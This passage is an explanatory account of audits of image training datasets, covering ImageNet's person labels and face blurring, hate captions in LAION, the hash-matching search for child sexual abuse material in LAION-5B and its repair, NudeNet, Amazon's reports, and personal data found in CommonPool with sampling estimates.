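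The students flagged 1,593 categories, which contained 600,040 pictures. Reports often describe all 1,593 labels as offensive, but they include many ordinary words. "Orphan", "Zen Buddhist" and "separatist" are on the list because a program should not guess such things from a photograph. The remaining 1,239 categories had 577,244 pictures.

Yang and colleagues then asked whether the remaining words describe anything visible. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how easily each word brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Only 158 categories, with 133,697 pictures, scored 4 or more, and the team recommended against training models on the other 1,081. The pictures collected for such words can be unrepresentative. A photograph rarely shows that someone is from the Bahamas, so the search engines had returned people in traditional costume for "Bahamian", and the workers who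 checked the pictures in 2009 had approved them.

The ratings are a rough guide. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, probably because the word made people think of a daughter they knew, although nothing visible distinguishes daughters from other women and girls. A model can also learn a category that scored low. A classifier that the team trained on 143 of the categories was right 89% of the time on "ancient", a person who lived in ancient times, because the pictures were mostly of ancient artefacts. An accuracy test would therefore not reveal that a model had learned a false picture of a group of people.

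In answer to the more basic objection, Yang and colleagues accepted that calling a label safe does not make it "possible, useful, or ethical" to infer it from a picture. They wondered whether even "bridegroom" should stay, because weddings differ so much between cultures, but they kept it and the practice of labelling people by how they look.

The removal took time. Gizmodo wrote in July 2020 that the 600,000 pictures had been removed in 2019, but that same week VentureBeat described the removal as a plan. In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced a new website that again offered the full dataset. The 1,000 competition categories had stayed available throughout. Only three of these describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so the review of labels hardly affected the part of ImageNet that most researchers use.

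### What blurring faces cost

People still appear throughout those 1,000 categories, for example sitting on chairs or walking dogs. To find the faces they wanted to hide, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, ran Amazon's face detector over 1,431,093 pictures and had Mechanical Turk workers correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures (17% of the pictures). In the bridegroom category, 97.5% of the pictures had a face.

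By these numbers, Prabhu and Birhane's census was a large undercount. Their face model found people in only 83,436 pictures, about a third as many, from a slightly smaller set. Models without human correction can therefore miss most of the people in a dataset. Even the corrected count missed some faces. In 20 categories that Yang and colleagues chose for their difficulty, the detector missed about two faces in every 50 pictures, and about one was still missing after workers corrected its output.

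The team then made two new versions of the dataset. In one they covered each face with a grey box. In the other they blurred it, using a mask with soft edges so that no border would show:

new picture = *m* × blurred picture + (1 − *m*) × original picture

Here *m* is close to 1 inside the face box and falls gradually to 0 outside it. They trained a range of neural networks on each version, three times each, and measured how often the right label was among a network's top five predictions. Blurring lowered this rate by 0.4 percentage points on average and grey boxes by 0.7.

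Losses were larger than average for things that people hold near their faces. *De-Facing ImageNet* reports a drop of 8.71% for masks and 8.93% for harmonicas. The team also tested each network on pictures treated the same way as its training data, so these results don't show how well a network trained on blurred faces would handle ordinary photographs. A second experiment is more informative about that. The team retrained the networks for four other tasks, including recognising facial attributes, and those first trained on blurred pictures did about as well as the rest.

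Blurring faces thus does little harm to the dataset's usefulness, but it protects people only in part. Yang and colleagues point out that someone can still recognise a person by their height or clothes, and that blurring faces doesn't hide other private details in a photograph, such as names and addresses. ImageNet's team told VentureBeat that they planned to replace the original competition pictures with the blurred ones (*ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*), but by then researchers around the world had copies of the originals on their computers.

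### Searching the captions of LAION-400M

Each of the 414 million pictures in LAION-400M has its own alt text, and there is no list of categories to review, so an auditor has to search. LAION had published a search page with the dataset, which used CLIP to find the pictures closest to a query. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reports that in September 2021, searches on this page for words as harmless as "big", "Asian", "Aunty" and "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) returned images from pornographic websites. Some showed rape, and others were faked pictures of famous women.

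LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the dataset was unsafe for work. The search results are compatible with that estimate, since 1% would be about 4 million pictures, easily enough to fill the first page of results for many queries. Birhane and colleagues also recognised that the search tool might favour such pictures. The searches prove that the dataset contained them, but can't show how common they were.

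The auditors searched the captions directly for three words, to get a number that did not depend on the search page. They found "Desi", a word for people from South Asia, in 34,516 captions, "Latina" in 37,769 and "nun" in 16,766. They then checked the caption and web address of each matching image-text pair for a list of terms such as "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult". At least one of these terms appeared in 34% of the "Desi" pairs, 28% of the "Latina" pairs and 16% of the "nun" pairs. LAION's filter had marked 79% of the "Desi" pairs with such terms as unlikely to be unsafe, and the auditors concluded that the filter was unreliable.

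That conclusion is probably right, but the test is too crude to show how bad the filter was. "Hot" and "adult" occur in many innocent captions. If the program also matched letters inside longer words, it would have found "hot" in every address that contained "photo". Some of the pairs that LAION's filter passed may therefore have been harmless. Birhane and colleagues say that proper filtering needs better methods than string matching. They could search the captions and addresses only because LAION had published its table.

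### Measuring hate in two LAION datasets

The auditors had also noticed harmless pictures with abusive captions, which an image-only filter would miss. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, to measure how common such captions were and whether they became more common as LAION's datasets grew. Captions are far easier to audit than pictures. The tables that contain them take up 54 gigabytes for LAION-400M and 321 gigabytes for LAION-2B-en, according to an earlier paper on the same comparison, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023).

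The team took 100,000 captions from each of the files that make up the two tables. They ran them through pysentimiento, a free program that detects racism and misogyny in text. It gives every caption three scores between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be hateful, to target a particular person or group, and to be aggressive. From these scores the team calculated what they call the Hate Content Rate:

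Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions with at least one score above *t*) / (all captions in the sample)

They set the threshold *t* at 0.5 for the main comparison. The last row of the table below shows the rates applied to the full datasets.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions in the sample | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Hate Content Rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292–0.304% | 0.341–0.347% |
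| Implied number in the full dataset | about 1.2 million | about 8 million |

Birhane and colleagues report that hateful content rose by "nearly 12%". This is a cautious estimate of the relative increase, because it compares the top of the first confidence interval with the bottom of the second. The central estimates differ by about 15%. In absolute terms, the rate rose by less than 0.05 percentage points, or roughly one extra hateful caption in every 2,200. The number of hateful captions grew more than sixfold, mainly because the dataset grew more than fivefold.

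The difference is small but not a sampling accident. It appeared at every threshold the team tried, and the rates for individual files clustered closely around their dataset's average. The difference also makes an audit of an early version a poor substitute for an audit of the next one. An auditor who applied even the upper estimate for LAION-400M to the larger dataset would have expected 7.1 million such captions, almost a million too few.

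The larger dataset's size may not have caused the difference, although the team's discussion of scale suggests it did. Birhane and colleagues mention two other possible causes: LAION lowered its CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, and it may have drawn on worse parts of the web. Two datasets are not enough to separate these causes, but a researcher could easily test the effect of the threshold. The similarity scores in LAION's table could be used to recalculate the rate for pairs above 0.3 and see whether the difference disappears.

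The comparison also showed that an image filter does little to remove hateful captions. LAION suggested excluding every picture with an unsafe-content score of 0.5 or more. Among those pictures, pysentimiento rated 6.25% of captions as hateful, against 0.24% among the rest. Because most pictures score below 0.5, about two thirds of the hateful captions would remain after filtering at these rates, though Birhane and colleagues call what remains "trace amounts".

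All of these figures depend on how pysentimiento classifies hateful speech. It gave a score of 0.90 to a political headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Readers would disagree about whether that headline is hateful or ordinary politics. A caption describing a scene of sexual domination scored 0.97, though it looks more like pornography than hate speech. Because the rates are so low, wrongly flagging only two in a thousand harmless captions would mean that more than half of the program's hits were mistakes. The comparison between the datasets is safer than the rates themselves, provided that the program makes the same mistakes on both.

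Pysentimiento must also miss some hateful captions. Its makers trained it to find racism and misogyny, so it may overlook other kinds of hatred. Birhane and colleagues know of no research on how well it handles different varieties of English, and they cite evidence that similar programs too often mistake African-American English for abuse.

A more basic limit is that a text filter checks only the caption. It would pass a pornographic picture with the alt text "Aunty", just as an image filter would pass an inoffensive photograph with a caption about sexual violence. Using both kinds of filter would catch more, but they would still miss a picture and a caption that are harmless separately and insulting together, as in many racist memes.

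## Matching fingerprints of known illegal images: LAION-5B

A caption can suggest that a picture shows the sexual abuse of a child, but anyone who opens the picture to check may be committing a crime. Most countries prohibit possession of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even by researchers. In the United States, viewing it or searching for it is also a federal offence, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). By 2023 some people who worked with LAION-5B had seen worrying captions, but nobody had established whether the dataset linked to illegal images.

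In December 2023, David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported finding "many hundreds of instances of known CSAM" (child sexual abuse material) in LAION-5B. His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, describes comparing the pictures' hashes, or fingerprints, with those of images that child-protection organisations had already identified. Thiel and his colleagues did not look at any of the material.

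### How the search worked

Thiel started in September 2023 after a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a LAION-5B entry with a caption that appeared to describe child abuse. Champandard told 404 Media that someone had reported a similar caption in August 2022. A LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and that he had removed the entry anyway. After Champandard raised the matter in public, Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none, but this was weak evidence because hardly anyone could legally look for it.

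Thiel's main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. His team sent the service web addresses from LAION's table. The service fetched each picture, computed its hash and compared it with a database of known abuse images. The team received only the results, so the pictures never reached Stanford's computers.

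In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel recalls that PhotoDNA accepted about five addresses per second. Checking all 5.85 billion at that rate would have taken 37 years, so the team had to choose which ones to check. None of the entries from the original tip matched. The team then selected entries by their captions and by the "not safe for work" score in LAION's own table, and some of these matched.

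The team sent the web addresses of its matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose analysts can legally view such images. The analysts confirmed which images showed abuse and identified any harmless ones that PhotoDNA had matched by mistake, as well as any showing people whose age they could not judge.

Errors at this stage would have spread, because the team used the confirmed matches as starting points for a second search. LAION had published the numbers CLIP uses to represent each picture. Pictures with similar content have similar numbers, so the team looked up the nearest neighbours of each confirmed match and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA as well. If a photograph of a toaster had been wrongly confirmed as a match, to use Thiel's example, the search would have returned more pictures of toasters.

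MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the counts for one segment of the dataset. The first search found 27 matches, and their neighbours gave 2,773 new candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those still online, about one in 22. These 88 matches represented 43 different images, some of which appeared as many as eight times.

PhotoDNA recognises only images already in its database, so the team also ran unmatched pictures through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, which estimates how likely a picture is to be CSAM that nobody has recorded yet. They did this on a temporary cloud system and sent the web addresses of the highest-scoring pictures to the Canadian Centre.

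The other method used cryptographic hashes, the kind LAION had computed for its pictures in early 2023. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child abuse images, gave the team access to its list of these hashes, which the team compared with those in LAION's metadata. Thiel called this "not the most desirable way to do it", because altering a single pixel prevents a match. But it was the only one of the four methods that did not require a working link to the image.

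### What the totals count

Thiel's report gives two main totals, and the press added a third. The largest, 3,226, counts the entries that the combined methods marked as suspected CSAM. Gizmodo attributed all of them to PhotoDNA, which was only one of the methods. Several entries can link to copies of the same picture, so the number of different pictures must be smaller.

The second total, 1,008, is the number of entries that outside experts validated. LAION describes them as links that still worked in December 2023 and led to "CSAM" or "likely CSAM". It is the best measure of what the investigation established, and most later accounts use it.

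*Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset* (David, 2023), published in The Verge, gave the third figure, "at least 1,679 illegal images". Other press totals near 1,675 seem to come from it. The Verge's figure lies between the other two and is probably a subtotal from some of the methods rather than a competing estimate.

All three are lower bounds on what LAION-5B once contained, though nobody outside confirmed about two thirds of the 3,226 entries, and some of those may have been legal. The report, as quoted by 404 Media, still calls its count "inherently a significant undercount". The databases are incomplete, many pictures had gone offline, Stanford had no access to the pictures that LAION originally downloaded, and LAION's "not safe for work" score, which had guided the search, is often wrong.

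The count was too low, partly because about 30% of the links the team checked were dead. If those links had led to CSAM as often as the working ones, the true total would have been 43% higher. Thiel told Hendrix that 30 to 50% was a reasonable estimate of the undercount from missing pictures alone, which follows from the share of dead links. His "gut feeling" was that the whole problem was two to five times what he had found.

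### LAION's filters and the takedown

LAION had known about the risk from the start. When it announced LAION-400M in 2021, it described steps to filter out CSAM using keywords and CLIP's analysis of each image. That year, a researcher asked in LAION's public chat how it dealt with illegal data. Richard Vencu, its lead engineer, answered that "there's no guarantee all of them are out" and that distributing a link to such an image could itself be illegal.

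Thiel criticised LAION for building these filters without consulting child-safety experts. Some of its keywords were legal terms that a model would hardly recognise in a picture. He thought a child-protection organisation could have helped LAION remove every known image while it was assembling the dataset. "Every" is too strong, since no hash database is complete and even perceptual hashes miss some altered copies. But LAION downloaded each picture once to compute its scores and could have checked perceptual hashes then, before any links stopped working.

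On 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, LAION (2023) announced that it was temporarily taking down all its datasets, including LAION-400M, "in an abundance of caution". After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it also stated that European law required the CSAM data to be deleted immediately. LAION acted much faster than Microsoft did with MS-Celeb-1M and, unlike Microsoft, told users why.

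LAION also complained that it heard of the investigation from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. People who discover a security hole in software normally first tell its makers, who can then fix it before attackers learn of it. That reasoning applies here, because anyone could download the table while Stanford was finishing its report.

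Stanford had meanwhile reported the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, and the pictures were being removed from the websites that hosted them, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. This helped the victims more than deleting entries from the dataset would have, since it removed the images for everyone. But Stanford could have warned LAION as well.

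### How LAION repaired the table

Thiel at first hoped to clean the dataset but became less optimistic as he worked. LAION's tables were stored in repositories that record every change, so deleting a few thousand rows would have created a public list of addresses of illegal images. Thiel told 404 Media that the datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", though he saw a case for keeping some copies for research.

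LAION spent eight months on a repair that avoided this problem. It worked with the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that can legally examine such images, and both supplied lists of hashes. LAION no longer had the pictures, but it still had their cryptographic hashes from early 2023. It now compared these with its partners' lists, without opening a single link. Thiel supplied a further list. LAION published a log of the results:

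| Date in 2024 | Supplier | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Internet Watch Foundation | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | Canadian Centre | 14 million | 1,129 |
| 26 March | Internet Watch Foundation, longer list | 2.2 million | 18, including the earlier 11 |
| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 entries as matches. The last three rows of the table add up to 2,861, presumably because some entries matched more than one list. If so, at most 1,147 of the removed entries matched the two charities' lists, and at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only Thiel's. His list was about 5,000 times shorter than theirs, but it presumably described files that his team had found in LAION-5B itself. The charities' hashes describe copies found elsewhere, and resizing an image changes its cryptographic hash.

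This weakens LAION's interpretation of its total. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, since many of the links are probably dead, and says this figure refutes claims of "many thousands". But it is an upper bound only for exact copies of files on the lists, and excludes altered copies and images that nobody has reported. It is also almost 1,000 lower than Thiel's count of suspected entries, and at least 1,400 of his 3,114 hashes matched nothing in LAION's records. A website that recompresses its pictures could cause such a mismatch, because Thiel's team would then have found a different file from the one LAION had hashed earlier.

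Besides matching hashes, LAION deleted entries that had both a high "not safe for work" score and suspicious words in their text, using keywords that child-protection organisations had recommended. This removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset, and may have caught many of the suspected images that the hashes missed. For a second, stricter version, LAION lowered the score required for removal and deleted about 176 million entries, most of them probably legal pornography or harmless pictures with a high score. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the pictures might reveal private information about children.

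LAION released both versions on 30 August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. LAION says the new dataset has 5,526,641,167 pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion, a larger drop than either round of deletions accounts for. Users have to state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel commended LAION for the improvements but also wanted models trained on the old data withdrawn.

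Because so many entries were deleted, users could also safely clean old copies by comparing the old table with the new one, without downloading everything again. The comparison yields tens of millions of entries to delete, most of them legal, so it does not single out the illegal ones. A small amount of harmless data is lost. A more precise deletion would have lost less, but it would have shown people where to look for the illegal images.

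### Why a random sample would probably have missed them

LAION's 2,236 matches among 5.85 billion entries amount to about one in 2.6 million. The probability that a random sample of *n* entries includes at least one of them is:

probability = 1 − (1 − 1/2,600,000)^*n*

A sample of 100,000 entries has about a 4% chance of including at least one illegal image, and a sample of a million has a 32% chance. For a 95% chance, an auditor would need about 7.8 million entries. Looking at each picture for one second would take a person just over a year of full-time work. The auditor would find three illegal images on average, and looking at them would break the law in many countries.

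PhotoDNA could have checked a sample that large in 18 days. The sample would have given a less biased estimate of how common known CSAM was, because it would not have depended on LAION's scores. But three matches are too few for a precise estimate, and removing them would have done little to clean the dataset. Thiel's targeted search was better for showing that the dataset contained illegal images and for finding as many of them as possible.

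The low rate is also a poor measure of the harm. Victims of abuse have an interest in having every copy removed, however large the dataset that contains it. Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, told 404 Media that for a child whose images have circulated, getting them excluded from anywhere on the internet, including datasets, "is massive".

### What hash matching leaves behind

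Hash matching can identify only images that someone has already found, examined and recorded. Every hash filter, including the one LAION applied in 2024, therefore misses new abuse images and old ones that nobody has reported. Classifiers such as Thorn's can flag suspected images, but a person with legal authority still has to look at them. Thiel hoped that child-protection organisations could use similarity searches like his to improve these classifiers.

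Auditors cannot use PhotoDNA to check images behind dead links. A company that downloaded the dataset in 2022 may still have an illegal image whose link has since died, and may have trained a model on it. LAION treats dead links as reassuring because nobody can reach an illegal image through them any more, but that is true only for someone who downloads the dataset today.

Known CSAM probably disappears from the web faster than other pictures, because organisations ask for its removal. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reports that half of the images it sends notices about come down within 24 hours, although 10% stay up for more than seven weeks. In Stanford's search, 30% of the links were dead, but the share of illegal images that had already gone may therefore have been higher. LAION was worried that about 1,000 links to known or likely CSAM still worked more than a year after it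 had assembled the dataset.

LAION's corrections also don't change similar datasets. Hong and colleagues note that the creators of DataComp's CommonPool acknowledge a substantial overlap with LAION-5B. Anyone who wants to apply LAION's corrections to CommonPool has to match the entries themselves. Thiel's team scanned only LAION's data, so Fortune (2023) warned that other public datasets might contain explicit images of children too.

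Later dataset makers did use the repaired table. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) builds a new set of captions on it. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used it to filter the English part of the original LAION-5B, the largest of the nine sources for their dataset of 103.8 million image-text pairs. After a first selection for size and visual quality, they had 121.1 million pairs. They then kept a LAION pair only if it also appeared in the stricter version of Re-LAION. This check removed 1.29 million pairs.

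They then ran three classifiers for unsafe content over the remaining pictures and deleted every picture that any of the three flagged. This removed another 1.19 million pictures, about 1% of the pool. The classifiers look for nudity and similar content, so a flag is not a finding of CSAM, and the team accepted deleting many harmless pictures in order to miss fewer unsafe ones. The number also doesn't show that LAION's repair failed, because the classifiers covered all of MONET's sources and used a different standard for "unsafe" than LAION did.

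Finally, Aubin and colleagues inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of unsafe images and found nothing more to remove. This check on the classifiers is useful but small for more than 118 million pictures, and the team acknowledges that no filter is complete. More than 18 million of MONET's pictures come from COYO, another dataset built from Common Crawl. The safety steps in the paper's main text do not include comparing these pictures with child-protection hash lists. A dataset that uses Re-LAION benefits from LAION's hash matching only for the pictures that came from LAION.

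### NudeNet

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection applied the same approach to a much smaller dataset, NudeNet, which researchers use to train programs that detect nudity. It contains more than 700,000 images that its maker gathered from social media, image hosts and pornography websites. The Centre reports in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it found nearly 680 images it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them showed victims whom the Centre knew of or the authorities had identified.

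That is about one image in 1,000, some 2,500 times the rate of matches in LAION-5B. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Canadian Centre's analysts could look at the images and counted a wider range of material than LAION's hash lists covered. NudeNet is also a collection of sexual images by design, so its makers were far more likely to pick up illegal ones than a program that collects pictures of everything. Still, the difference is large enough that people who build datasets of sexual images have a particularly strong reason to check them.

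The figure of 680 is again a minimum, because the Canadian Centre did not search for abuse images that were new to it. But NudeNet consists of picture files rather than links, so dead links did not stop the analysts from comparing its contents with their records. For the same reason, everyone who had downloaded NudeNet had the illegal images on their own computer, even if the original websites had since deleted them.

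A file-sharing site for researchers had offered the dataset since June 2019. After the Canadian Centre sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available there. The Centre also found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. Researchers who used the images probably had illegal files without knowing it, while those who used the classifier or model had only the trained program, which contains no pictures.

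The Canadian Centre recommends that university ethics boards ask where a project's training data came from and require reasonable steps to keep CSAM out. A board could easily have asked this about NudeNet, but one that followed Stanford's rule on public images might never have considered NudeNet's contents.

### Companies scanning their own data

Stanford could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published the table. Thiel told Hendrix he suspected that other image generators' training data had the same problem to varying degrees, but that nobody outside the companies could check. The public learns about those datasets mainly from the reports that companies send to NCMEC, most of which come from Amazon.

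In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that during 2025 Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in data gathered to improve its AI models, and had removed them before training. NCMEC's later figures are higher. It attributes 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025 to Amazon AI Services. According to NCMEC's page on its 2025 data, Amazon's reports concerned potential CSAM in AI training datasets.

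Another total, "more than 400,000", appeared in November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* takes it from Childlight, a child-safety research institute that cites NCMEC. This figure is what remains of the 1.5 million after subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million reports, which Childlight discusses separately. All of these numbers count reports, not distinct images or victims.

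Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, although much of the press attributed the increase to AI-generated abuse images. Amazon's software had compared files with a database of known CSAM, and about 99.97% of the reports came from scanning "non-proprietary training data", according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The reports concerned photographs and videos of real children that were already in circulation. Amazon's 380,000 reports made up at least 78% of all AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, according to a letter published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

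Amazon's figure is still hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how many files it scanned or how it counted matches. At LAION's rate of one match in 2.6 million, 1.1 million matches would require nearly 3 trillion pictures, about 500 times as many as LAION-5B has. Amazon probably did not scan that many different pictures. Its data may have contained more CSAM, its software may have accepted looser matches than LAION's exact hashes, or it may have reported the same files repeatedly.

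Companies other than Amazon sent far fewer reports of CSAM in AI training data, just over 12,000 in total, according to NCMEC's first look at its 2025 data. They may have reported less because they scanned less, not because their data was cleaner. US law requires online services to report CSAM they become aware of but doesn't require them to search for it. Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* lists Amazon among the companies that signed a set of child-safety principles for generative AI and agreed to report their progress, which Amazon agreed to do once a year.

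Amazon's scan kept known images out of its models, a protection that developers using LAION's table lacked because LAION had not run a hash check. But the scan did little to get the images off the web. NCMEC found no actionable information in any of the 1.1 million reports, and child-safety officials told Bloomberg that Amazon had not disclosed where the files came from. Amazon responded in a statement to Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the necessary detail. A link table includes the address of each picture, so Stanford could pass those addresses on. A company that wants its scans to help the victims would have to keep the same record for every file it collects.

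## Sampling by hand: children's photos, medical records and identity documents

Child-protection organisations have spent years cataloguing images of abuse, so a program can search a dataset for them. Nobody keeps a similar catalogue of family photographs, medical records or passports. People have to find these by looking at the pictures, and a team can look at only a tiny part of a web-scale dataset.

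### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

The international advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2024) reported in June 2024 that it had found 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. Its July report, *Australia* (2024), describes 190 photographs of Australian children. After LAION released the repaired Re-LAION-5B, Human Rights Watch gave totals of 358 Brazilian and 362 Australian children. These figures are for children rather than photographs, and one photograph can show several children.

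Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, or fewer than 5,850 of its 5.85 billion entries. If it had chosen those entries at random, the 170 photographs of Brazilian children it found would imply at least 170 million in the full dataset, which is implausible for a dataset drawn from the whole web. Neither report describes how the group chose what to review, but it almost certainly searched for children from the two countries. Its counts are therefore minimums and can't be used to estimate the total number of such photographs in the dataset.

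The reports are more informative about how easily a stranger could identify the children. One photograph shows two boys, aged 3 and 4, in front of a mural. Its caption gives their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch could not find this information anywhere else online. Another photograph shows a two-year-old girl touching the fingers of her newborn sister. The caption and the data embedded in the file reveal both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born.

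Many of the photographs came from family blogs, schools or photographers the parents had hired, and did not turn up in ordinary web searches. One was a still from an unlisted YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. YouTube keeps unlisted videos out of its search results, but anyone with the link can watch them, so the setting protects people only as long as nobody publishes the link where a crawler can find it.

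Human Rights Watch also connects the photographs to sexual deepfakes, because models trained on LAION-5B can produce realistic pictures of children. Its evidence for this link is weaker. At least 85 Brazilian girls reported that classmates had made such images of them, and about 50 girls in Melbourne reported similar abuse, but the perpetrators used pictures from the girls' own social media. The reports don't show which tools the perpetrators used, or whether the children's photographs in LAION-5B made any difference.

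LAION confirmed that the photographs were in its dataset and promised to remove them. It also argued that children and their guardians could best protect themselves by taking the originals off the internet. That would keep the pictures out of future datasets, but families could hardly act on this advice until someone told them that LAION had linked to their photographs. Human Rights Watch later confirmed that the photographs it had reported were gone from the repaired version, though photographs of any children it had not come across are probably still there.

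### A patient's photographs

In September 2022 an artist who uses the name Lapine searched LAION-5B for pictures of herself and found two before-and-after photographs of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* reports that she published the consent form, which allowed the photographs to be used only for her personal records. The doctor died in 2018. According to PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022), Lapine told Ars Technica that someone had stolen the image from his files. This is her inference, though the form makes it unlikely that anyone published the pictures with her permission.

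Lapine's name did not appear with the photographs, so an auditor who searched the captions for names would have missed them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 465*, Ars Technica confirmed that the dataset referred to her pictures and found thousands of similar photographs of patients. Some of those patients may have agreed to publication, for example in a medical journal or a clinic's advertising, but a picture and its caption rarely show whether they did. In Lapine's case, the evidence of what she had agreed to was a form she had kept for nine years.

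Hong and colleagues recount that when Lapine wanted the pictures removed, one of LAION-5B's creators replied that the website was responsible, since LAION's team "are not hosting any of these images". LAION did not host the pictures, but it could have deleted the rows in its dataset that pointed to them, whatever the website did.

### Documents in a thousandth of CommonPool

Hong and colleagues could estimate how many such pictures a dataset contains, which Lapine and Human Rights Watch could not, because they started from a random sample. CommonPool, DataComp's link table, has a small version with 12.8 million pairs drawn at random, a thousandth of the whole. The team got about 10 million pictures from the links that still worked.

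Ten million pictures are still too many to view, so software flagged the ones for people to check. One program extracted any text inside the pictures. Another, Microsoft's Presidio, searched that text and the captions for names, addresses, card numbers and other personal details. The first program found only 68% of the words in a test on 100 pictures, and Presidio sometimes mistook random strings of digits for account numbers. The team inspected the flagged entries and counted those that met its criteria, which removed false alarms but could not recover anything the software had missed.

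| Part of the entry | What the team looked for | What it found in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Caption and text in the picture | Full names together with religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation | 142 entries, 139 of them with a face |
| Picture | Identity documents and payment cards | Several kinds, with no total |
| Picture | Résumés and cover letters | 805 that looked real, 168 of them matched to a person online |
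| Web address | Websites certified under US rules on children's privacy | 315 entries, 14 of them with a child's face |
| Camera data in the file | Exact locations | Coordinates in 28.6% of a subsample of location-tagged pictures |
| Face annotations | Faces that the blurring tool had missed | 854 pictures in a subsample of 100,000 |

The identity documents included passports from various countries, US driving licences and social security numbers. Hong and colleagues also found payment cards that showed the holder's name and security code. They give no total for any of these items. Presidio flagged possible government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions, but many of those flags were wrong, so its raw counts can't be used instead. Some pictures showed fake documents, and most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities. But the team also found a child's passport, and a photograph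 of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's full name and condition in the caption. News sites and blogs had published many of the pictures of children, perhaps with the parents' consent to publication there.

One military document contained a social security number. The team traced the document to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool linked to a copy on a different website. Deleting the original post would not have removed the document from the dataset.

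The team counted résumés more systematically. It searched the text in the pictures for words such as "curriculum vitae" and downloaded 3,634 matching pictures. Removing illegible documents and obvious fakes left 805. The researchers then looked for each person online and confirmed 168 of the résumés, accepting a match only if a LinkedIn profile or news article shared the name and at least three other details, such as a job title or graduation year.

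Of these 168 résumés, 112 gave a physical address. Others listed disabilities, criminal records or passport numbers, and some included details about other people, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children. Job seekers often publish their résumés on purpose, so finding one online doesn't mean it was leaked. But most of the résumés whose age the team could trace were online before 2022, when few applicants would have expected anyone to train an image generator on them.

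### From the sample to the whole dataset

If *k* of *n* randomly chosen entries show something, the best estimate for a dataset of *N* entries is:

estimate = *N* × *k* / *n*

A different random sample would have given a slightly different *k*. For things that are rare in the dataset but turn up at least a few dozen times in the sample, the range that allows for this is about:

interval = *N* × (*k* ± 1.96 × √*k*) / *n*

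The factor 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. If auditors drew many samples and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true number. For the résumés, *k* is 168, *n* is 12.8 million and *N* is 12.8 billion, so the estimate is 168,000, with an interval from about 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues give a wider interval, 136,000 to 200,000, because they made several estimates from the same data and wanted to limit the chance that any of them was wrong. Their headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that interval.

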